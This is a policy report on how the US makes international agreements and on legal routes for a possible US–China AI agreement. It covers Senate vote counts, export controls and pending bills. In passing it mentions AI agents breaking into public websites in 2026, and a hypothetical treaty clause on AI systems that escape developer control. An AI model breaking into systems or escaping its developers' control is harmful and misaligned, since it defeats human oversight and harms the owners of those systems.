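Goldsmith estimates that about 85 per cent of binding agreements rest on a statute that Congress passed in advance. Treaties make up 6 per cent, and agreements that rest on the president's constitutional powers alone make up 8 per cent. Agreements that both houses approved after seeing the text, such as NAFTA, make up less than 1 per cent.

The figure of 85 per cent depends on a generous idea of permission. After a lawsuit, Hathaway and colleagues obtained 5,689 memos that the State Department had sent to Congress with executive agreements between January 1989 and January 2017. Each memo was supposed to cite the legal authority for the agreement. The researchers spent two years reading about 1,000 different authorities and graded each memo by the strongest one it cited:

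| Strongest authority cited | Memos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A law that expressly lets the president conclude agreements | 2,521 | 44% |
| A law that only allows negotiation, aid or cooperation | 1,799 | 32% |
| A law or document that gives no such power | 983 | 17% |
| The Constitution alone | 374 | 7% |
| Nothing | 12 | 0.2% |

One provision that merely describes the secretary of state's job appeared 571 times. If only express permission counts, Congress authorised roughly 41 per cent (0.44 × 94 per cent) of all binding agreements in advance, about half of Goldsmith's estimate.

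Even that may be slightly too high. The researchers randomly sampled 93 agreements whose memos cited an express permission, and in about a quarter of them the cited law did not cover that particular agreement. More than half of those memos also cited another law that did cover it. In three cases the law gave no support at all. One was a debt agreement with Peru, which relied on statutes for countries that could borrow from the World Bank's fund for poor countries, although Peru could not.

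The memos are also incomplete. For the same years, HeinOnline, a commercial database, held the texts of 2,027 agreements for which the department produced no memo. Some of these were treaties or non-binding documents, which did not need a memo. After checking a random sample, Hathaway and colleagues concluded that the department had either failed to report well over a thousand agreements or not handed over all its records. Officials had misfiled the memo for a 2014 security agreement that kept almost 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. Counts of executive agreements are therefore probably too low, and the true share of treaties is probably below 6 per cent.

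### Why the same subject can take either form

Some scholars argue that presidents can use treaties and congressional-executive agreements interchangeably, while others argue that each form covers different subjects. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) tested both claims against American practice between 1980 and 2000. She counted 375 Senate-approved treaties and 2,744 executive agreements, leaving out the agreements that most obviously rested on the president's own powers.

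| Subject | Treaties | Congressional-executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Extradition and criminal assistance | 103 | None found on extradition |
| Taxation | 73 | None found |
| Investment | 43 | 77 |
| Fisheries (for treaties, also wildlife) | 25 | 30 |
| Arms control | 15 | None found |
| Maritime matters | 15 | 25 |
| Human rights | 5 | None found |
| Agriculture | 1 | 167 |
| Atomic energy | 1 | 117 |

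Neither theory fits. Presidents used only treaties for extradition and human rights, but both forms for investment, fisheries and shipping. The number of countries involved does not explain the choice either. About 35 per cent of treaties had more than two parties, compared with 6 per cent of executive agreements, but executive agreements were so common that they still made up a slight majority of multilateral agreements. Hathaway concluded that the pattern came from historical accidents and had no rational basis.

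Her method was rough. For each subject, she and an assistant searched federal statutes for a law authorising agreements. If they found one, she counted all the listed agreements on that subject as congressional-executive. The later study of the memos suggests that Congress had not clearly authorised many of these agreements.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, suggests a reason for part of the pattern. She used a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. One group of assistants judged whether unpredictable events could change what each country gained from an agreement, and a separate group recorded the agreement's terms. Among the 76 US agreements, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed end date.

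In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, the United States made four agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm products, and changed the goods and amounts each time. Asking two-thirds of the Senate to approve each new list would have made little sense. This reasoning explains the agricultural agreements in Hathaway's table well, but not why both houses of Congress vote on lasting trade agreements while only the Senate votes on lasting tax agreements.

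### Evasion or efficiency?

Krutz and Peake, in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, favour the view that presidents use executive agreements to work more efficiently rather than to evade the Senate. Presidents who wanted to evade the Senate should use these agreements most for deals that senators would reject, while presidents who wanted efficiency should use them for routine business and meet little objection from Congress.

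The State Department reported about 200 executive agreements a year to Congress between 1989 and 2017, many times the number of treaties the Senate has ever handled in a year. Former committee staff told Hathaway and colleagues that they did not have time to review even these reports carefully.

Evasion is harder to rule out, because there are few agreements that presidents might want to keep from the Senate. Obama sent the Senate about 18 fewer treaties a year than Clinton did, and made about 109 fewer executive agreements a year. Even if Obama had turned 18 treaties a year into executive agreements, the total number of executive agreements would still have fallen.

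These counts also give the Paris Agreement the same weight as an agreement about Peace Corps volunteers. Obama had little hope of getting Senate consent for the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal, and he chose forms that did not need it. Presidents can use executive agreements mainly for efficiency and still avoid the Senate on a few of the most important commitments. Bradley and colleagues found that most of the consequential agreements of the previous three administrations were non-binding.

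Jeffrey Peake's later research gives politics a larger role. Clemson News reported that he and his students at Clemson University coded 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements over nearly a decade. In a Lawfare podcast interview about the resulting book, *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, he discussed how domestic politics explains the decline of treaties.

### How survival analysis works

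Researchers don't know how long agreements that are still in force will last. They can account for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method estimates the chance that an agreement will end in each period, using only the agreements still under observation.

Suppose a researcher follows ten agreements. Two end in their fifth year, so 80 per cent survive that long. Two others are so new that the data stop after seven years, with both still in force. That leaves six to follow into the tenth year, when three of them end. The estimated chance of lasting more than ten years is:

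8/10 × 3/6 = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

If the researcher had counted the two new agreements as ten-year survivors, the answer would have been 50 per cent, but nobody has yet observed whether they will last ten years. Leaving them out would have given 37.5 per cent and ignored the fact that both lasted seven years.

Studies of delay in the Senate need the same method. The Senate approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden 23 days after receiving the protocols, but took 11 years to approve the tax treaty with Chile. The average waiting time for approved treaties would make the Senate look faster than it is, because it leaves out those still pending, such as a labour convention that has been waiting since 1949. That average would also leave out treaties that presidents signed but never submitted, which Peake's students recorded separately.

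### Do treaties last longer?

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko used survival analysis in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) to compare how long treaties and executive agreements made between 1982 and 2012 lasted. His main source was *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of agreements, and he counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list. Treaties were less likely than executive agreements to disappear in any given year, even after he accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and the degree to which control of the government was divided between the political parties.

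Nyarko's result provides little evidence about whether Hathaway's proposal would work. It seems to contradict her expectation that congressional-executive agreements would be the more reliable form, but she meant agreements that both houses approve after negotiation. She found only a small number of those, and almost all the executive agreements in Nyarko's data were of other kinds.

Koremenos objects that Nyarko did not allow for how long each agreement was meant to last. Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 100 treaties and 60 out of 100 executive agreements have five-year terms. All of these end on time, and no government leaves any agreement early. After six years, 90 per cent of the treaties but only 40 per cent of the executive agreements would still be in force, although governments had kept every promise.

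Some treaties end on schedule too. START I expired in December 2009 and New START replaced it, so limits on American and Russian long-range weapons outlasted the first treaty. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also had a fixed term, which let governments renegotiate each country's export quota. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. Koremenos argues that the end date made cooperation possible, because African producers with growing harvests would not have accepted permanent quotas.

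Her criticism is convincing, though it does not prove that treaties and executive agreements are equally durable. She showed that executive agreements more often have end dates, but she did not repeat Nyarko's analysis to see whether the gap in durability disappears once those dates are taken into account. A fair test would count only early withdrawals, or treat each series of renewed agreements as a single agreement.

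*Treaties in Force* also doesn't reliably show whether governments keep their promises. New START, for example, remained in force for three years after Russia suspended its participation. The list leaves out political commitments such as the 2015 Iran deal, and Nyarko's data end before Trump's withdrawals began.

### Would the same agreement last longer as a treaty?

Presidents choose the form of each agreement, and they may send the Senate the ones they already expect to last. Treaties would then last longer even if the Senate's vote had no effect, and a better measure of durability would not solve this problem. Nyarko's comparison within subjects and presidencies reduces it, but cannot account for differences between agreements on the same subject that only the negotiators knew about.

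Republican opposition to the Paris Agreement, for example, gave Obama a reason to avoid Congress and Trump a reason to leave. The agreement might have been just as fragile if the Senate had somehow approved it as a treaty. Selection could also work in the other direction. If presidents seek Senate consent for the agreements they most fear a successor will abandon, a simple comparison would make treaties look less durable than they are.

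The famous cases do not clearly favor either form. The Algiers Accords, a sole executive agreement, have been in force since 1981. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously. But these cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often presidents leave each kind of agreement.

Treaties could still be useful to foreign governments as a signal. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine compares asking why presidents bother with treaties to asking why some people still post holiday cards when they could send an email. One answer is that the extra effort shows they are serious. A president who spends months winning 67 votes probably cares about the agreement. Similarly, in the "ratification premium" model, concessions to hawkish senators can suggest that an arms treaty is safe. Vladimir Putin wanted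 the 2002 limits on nuclear warheads in a treaty, although Bush would have been content with something less formal.

Choosing a treaty signals commitment only if presidents save treaties for promises they mean to keep. The signal would lose much of its value if foreign governments insisted on a treaty every time. A president's refusal to seek a treaty is also hard to interpret now, because even a president who intends to keep a promise may be unable to get 67 votes in the Senate.

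## AI commitments the United States has made, and the votes for more

By early December 2026 the United States had ratified no treaty devoted to artificial intelligence. It had signed one, a Council of Europe convention, and had made several political commitments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to more in 2026, but a later US president could drop those without breaking international law.

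### Commitments before 2026

In February 2023 the State Department published a political declaration on the military use of AI, and by the end of 2024 more than 50 countries had endorsed it, though China had not. The endorsing countries pledged to test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out.

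The promise on nuclear weapons reappeared in September 2024, in a non-binding "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted it, including the United States but not China. On 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only that decision, so either military could still use AI to detect an attack or suggest targets. It also provides no way to check compliance.

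The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. The convention requires governments to make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights. Each government can choose how to deal with private companies, and national security is exempt. This is the one AI agreement that would bind the United States if a president ratified it, but Biden did not send it to the Senate before he left office, and there is no sign that Trump has.

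In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, supported the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and he warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The statement was not binding, so the United States could have signed it without a vote in Congress.

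| Date | Text | United States | China | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Joined | Joined | Political commitment |
| November 2023 | Declaration on military AI | Led and endorsed | Did not endorse | Political commitment |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Did not sign | Binding on countries that ratify |
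| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Political commitment |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | Political commitment |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed | Political commitment |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Political commitment |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | Announced by the treasury secretary | Not in the official account | Oral understanding, with no published text |

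### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and two new economic boards but does not mention AI. In a television interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss "best practices" for keeping advanced AI models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the governments.

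The first written results came from Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They published separate texts instead of a joint one. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

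The most visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is their name for AI. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term for all AI, not only systems more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on terminology. The difference would matter more in a binding agreement, because a negotiator could argue that "super intelligence" covers only the most powerful systems.

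Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement that created the hotline specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, and a second agreement in 1971 listed events that required a warning, such as unidentified objects on missile-warning radar. Presidents made both agreements without seeking Senate consent. The AI channel could develop in the same way, but the published texts from September contain no technical arrangements or list of events.

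The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

Two days after the Chinese text appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

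### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. His description of the understanding varied. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

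The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the last would let a commander approve an operation and then leave the individual attacks to machines. Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major".

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention any understanding on military AI. Xi's call is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is his own recommendation rather than a joint commitment, and it does not specifically mention weapons. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

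| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | A human must be involved in major operations (Bessent) | Not mentioned |
| General safety, after Shenzhen | At least "minimum guardrails" (Trump) | Closer communication on safety risks and human control (Xi) |

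Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the AI Dialogue, although its next session was due that month. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

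Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but contains nothing on AI, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows. The leaders set no timetable for that dialogue, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

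The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment than the September texts. Congress may also find it harder to examine, since the Case Act has no clear rule for oral political commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

### What senators want

On 23 September, just before the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, whose other signers included Maria Cantwell of Washington, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. They wanted standards for developing and testing advanced models, human control over autonomous systems and technical ways to verify compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's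 *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they compared the task to nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, which produced verifiable agreements despite deep distrust. They did not want new domestic safeguards to wait for an agreement. The United States then had a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, while China reportedly required tests and registration for some uses of AI.

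Earlier that month, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had called for a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, 2026). His model was Ronald Reagan's treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev on intermediate-range missiles. The 17 senators asked for a "formal agreement", which could be a treaty or a statute approved by both houses.

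Other Democrats are more cautious. In May Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and feared that talks would help it steal intellectual property. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, pressed Trump in September to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. A senator could support both chip limits and an agreement, but China might ask the United States to relax those limits in return for accepting safety rules.

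Republicans have also taken different positions. James Lankford of Oklahoma backed the administration's plan for talks and told Semafor that he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on the limits of AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed a law in January 2025 to cut off American cooperation with China on AI research, and later joined Blumenthal in proposing federal tests for advanced AI systems. Support for regulating AI companies at home therefore does not reliably predict how a senator would vote on an agreement with China.

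None of these senators was responding to a finished text. Lankford and Kim were discussing talks, and the letter's signatories had not seen what China would demand. Many senators who supported a moratorium on nuclear tests still rejected the test ban treaty.

Polls also give only indirect evidence. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults, including large majorities of both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The question did not mention China, and a voter who supports rules for American companies may still object to a treaty if they expect China to cheat.

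### Trump's position

Trump has endorsed "minimum guardrails" but opposes strict limits. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to "control and suppress SI," BigGo Finance reported. He has also said that beating China matters most in AI, according to Berkowitz. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Xi's emphasis on human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity.

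These statements leave room for an incident channel, rules to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or a promise to involve humans in military decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with a pause or binding limits on how companies develop AI. Trump does not have to submit an agreement he does not want, however many senators might support it.

### Counting to 67, 60 and 51

The 2024 elections gave Republicans 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and Democrats and the independents who sit with them 47. The Senate elected in November 2026 meets on 3 January 2027. The votes that Trump would need from Democrats and independents depend on how many Republicans sit in it:

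votes needed from the other party = votes required − Republican seats.

The table applies this to different party balances, assuming that all 100 senators vote and every Republican supports the agreement. In the last column, Vance breaks a 50–50 tie, as the vice president may on ordinary legislation.

| Republican seats | Needed for consent to a treaty (67) | Needed to end debate on a bill (60) | Needed to pass a bill by simple majority |
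|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| 53 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 52 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 51 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| 49 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| 48 | 19 | 12 | 2 |
| 47 | 20 | 13 | 3 |

A bill also has to pass the House, and the last column applies only without a filibuster or under a fast-track law.

If all 17 signatories of the September letter and all 53 Republicans voted for a treaty, it would have 70 votes, so Trump could lose only three Republicans unless other Democrats joined. With 50 Republicans, he could lose none. For a bill that needed 60 votes, he could lose ten Republicans in the first case and seven in the second. A coalition for a statute therefore seems possible, but a treaty would need almost every Republican or many more Democrats.

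Suppose instead that all 47 Democrats and independents in the Senate elected in 2024 had supported a treaty. It would still have needed 20 Republican votes, seven more than New START received in 2010. A Democratic president could face the same problem. If Democrats held 50 seats, a treaty would need 17 Republican votes, and ending debate on a bill would need ten.

### Could a hawk on China win more easily?

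Senators tend to trust an arms control treaty more when a hawk signs it than when a dove does, and Trump arguably has that advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies could rent. Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If an administration with these views accepted limits on American AI, Republicans would have less reason to suspect it of being naive about China.

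But Trump has not been consistently hawkish. He still allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, and he has sought closer relations with Xi. After the Beijing summit, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, said that dialogue with China was important but Trump had failed to protect American technological leadership. Senators who think he wants a deal for its own sake would be less reassured by his signature.

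Trump would also need Democratic votes for a treaty, and his reputation among Republicans would not help him get them. Democrats could ask for verification or for stronger domestic AI rules, which he has resisted. Even so, 17 Democrats have already asked him for an agreement, and no comparable group of Republicans has asked a Democratic president for one. Trump would probably have a better chance than a Democratic president of getting the same text through the Senate. But his opposition to strong rules makes him less likely to negotiate a text with binding limits.

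## Legal routes for a US–China agreement on AI

The United States and China have not drafted a binding agreement on AI, so an invented one is the easiest way to compare the legal routes. Suppose the two governments agreed on these five clauses, which neither has proposed:

1. **Incidents.** Each government tells the other within 72 hours if an AI system breaks into outside computers or escapes its developer's control.
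2. **Computing clusters.** Each reports every data centre in its territory with the computing power of at least 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.
3. **Training cap.** Neither allows anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform.
4. **Inspection.** Each admits the other's inspectors to the private data centres it has reported.
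5. **Chips.** In return, the United States lets China buy AI chips up to Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation.

Either government could leave on a year's notice.

The reporting threshold and the cap fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, on the assumptions used by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A data centre at the reporting threshold would therefore reach the cap in:

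10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

A data centre a tenth of that size would need more than three years, so anyone who wanted to break the cap quickly would have to use a reportable data centre or link several smaller ones.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their much stricter draft would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the hypothetical limit, and require governments to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

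### What the president could do without Congress

| Clause | Under existing law | With a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Pass on what the government knows and ask companies for voluntary reports | Require companies to report incidents |
| Clusters | Use satellite images and public records, and perhaps require some reports | Create a lasting duty to report, with penalties |
| Training cap | Press companies to comply | Forbid larger training runs inside the United States |
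| Inspection | Invite inspectors to sites whose owners agree | Give inspectors a right of entry, with warrants, and protect trade secrets |
| Chips | Relax controls by regulation | Lift a ban on Blackwell sales, if Congress enacts one |

The president's strongest power is over exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department requires licences to export "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department loosened its rules for Nvidia's H200 chip on 15 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The department had normally refused licences to sell such chips to China, but it now considers applications case by case.

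It is less clear whether the act covers AI models. In 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the Commerce Department had no clear authority over transfers of AI systems, and supported a bill to provide that authority. But Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the act as already covering commercial AI.

The administration acted on the broader reading on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not limit access to Americans alone, so it switched the models off worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later.

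Export law can work very quickly, but it does not let a president cap AI training, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps the model there is not exporting anything.

Officials can still influence what companies do at home by threatening export controls. On 2 June Trump had set up a voluntary process for the government to review advanced models before their release. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. A president could press companies to respect a training cap in the same way, but China would have no published rule to check and a successor could end the pressure.

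Emergency powers would add little. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Carter used to freeze Iranian property, covers only transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could stop American companies from renting computing power to particular Chinese customers, but most domestic training involves no such transaction. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so presidents cannot assume courts will read it broadly. An article in Lawfare on whether a president could require government vetting of AI models quickly dismisses the act as a basis for such a requirement.

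The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more useful for the second clause. It lets the government prioritise defence orders and collect information from industry. Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to make companies disclose how they trained and tested their largest models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). His order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about the power of 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

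The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that parts of Biden's order went beyond the act, which earlier presidents had used for shortages and production crises. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Even on a generous reading, a power to collect information about a training run does not allow the government to forbid it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that existing laws could provide some of the authority needed, but that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

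### The bill that could block the chip clause

In early December 2026 the chip clause was the easiest for a president to carry out, but Congress was close to changing that with the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version on 21 January by 42 votes to 2. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes its main provisions:

- The Commerce Department must give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before it licenses chips such as the H200 for China. Congress can block the licence by joint resolution.
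- The department must refuse every licence for more powerful chips, including the best Blackwells. The president cannot waive this rule.
- Existing licences end, and the department can issue no new ones until the administration has given Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI.

The 30-day review is modeled on the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, and none has stopped a sale, because a president can veto them. The review would therefore probably not prevent H200 sales. Lifting the ban on Blackwells would require a new law.

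Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had the AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to this and two other chip measures.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach all three to the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this version would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months. If it became law in December, no president could carry out the fifth clause before mid-2028 without another act of Congress. Congress might override a veto, as it did in January 2021 after Trump vetoed an earlier defence bill.

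Trading chips for Chinese safety promises, such as a limit on training, would at least avoid a legal problem with the current sales, because a promise is neither a fee nor a tax. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200 chips that enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service points out that the export control law forbids fees connected with licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

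### The statute that the other clauses would need

Scher and colleagues' draft shows how much domestic law a strict agreement would require. Each country would have to:

- create or empower an agency to police banned AI research, and pass laws with penalties severe enough to deter it;
- find all its clusters above 16 H100s within 120 days and bring them into declared, monitored sites;
- let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it;
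- protect employees who report violations, even if their contracts forbid it.

The United States would struggle to meet those deadlines. Congress took almost 18 months to pass a statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and officials need a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. The draft is also inconsistent with a separate timetable in the same paper, which allows two years to register the smallest clusters. The paper does point to some useful precedents, including the two resident inspectors the federal government already keeps at each commercial nuclear power plant and its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that its drafters are not experts in international law and expects governments to split its contents among several treaties.

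The hypothetical agreement would need a simpler statute, because it neither restricts research nor requires anyone to move chips. Congress would have to require reports on incidents and clusters, forbid training above the cap, provide for inspections and set penalties. Two pending bills contain some of these provisions.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They pressed for a vote in September 2026 after AI agents broke into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their programme could collect much of the information that the first two clauses require. Congress would still have to add the cap and a right of entry for Chinese inspectors.

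The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, goes further than the hypothetical agreement. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before starting development, so the department could enforce a training cap. The department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that some in the technology industry opposed a domestic pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet that objection by writing a cap that takes effect only once China has accepted the same limit.

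Neither bill had become law by early December. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against smothering American innovation, and in September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

### Would a training cap be an arms limit?

Under § 2573, a binding promise to limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way needs either a treaty or a statute. No court has decided whether an AI model counts as an armament.

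Section 2573 probably covers the hypothetical cap. The cap applies to everyone, so it would also stop the Pentagon from training a larger model, which looks like a limit on military capability. Private companies train the largest language models for mostly civilian customers, and a commercial model is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but the government wants to use these models in war and restricts chip exports partly because of their military value.

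If the two governments exempted their armed forces, the section would probably not apply. But either government could then exceed the cap in a military data centre closed to inspectors.

Whether a training cap counts as an arms limit would make little difference to the choice of route. Section 2573 rules out only a binding promise that a president makes alone, and a president cannot enforce a training cap alone anyway. But senators who consider the cap an arms limit could cite the Senate's past declarations and insist on a treaty.

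### Four routes compared

| Route | Approvals | Likely delay | Conditions senators might demand | What a hostile successor could undo at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, then a statute | Eight months or more for consent, as with New START, plus time for the statute | Yearly proof of Chinese compliance; limits on inspections; money for American AI | Chip licences; could also start the year's notice to withdraw |
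| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, with 60 senators to end debate | About four months with wide support, as with SALT I; otherwise perhaps a year or more | The same, plus an expiry date or limits on withdrawal | Chip licences; could give notice unless Congress had restricted withdrawal |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Almost none | No vote to which they could attach conditions, but Congress could refuse funds | Chip licences and any controls made by order; could also give notice |
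| Political commitment with a domestic statute | The president for the commitment; both houses for the statute | None for the commitment; months or years for the statute | Regular reports; suspension of the cap if China cheats | The commitment and chip licences, but not the statute |

Even with a treaty, the president would need Congress to pass a statute. Lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot by itself create a federal crime or spend money, so Congress would have to set the penalties and fund the inspectors.

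One advantage of the treaty route is that the chip clause might override a statutory ban on Blackwell sales without a vote in the House. When a self-executing treaty provision conflicts with a statute, American courts apply the later of the two. But the House would have good reason to resist, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. A president who wanted other countries and companies to rely on the clause would do better to have Congress amend the ban.

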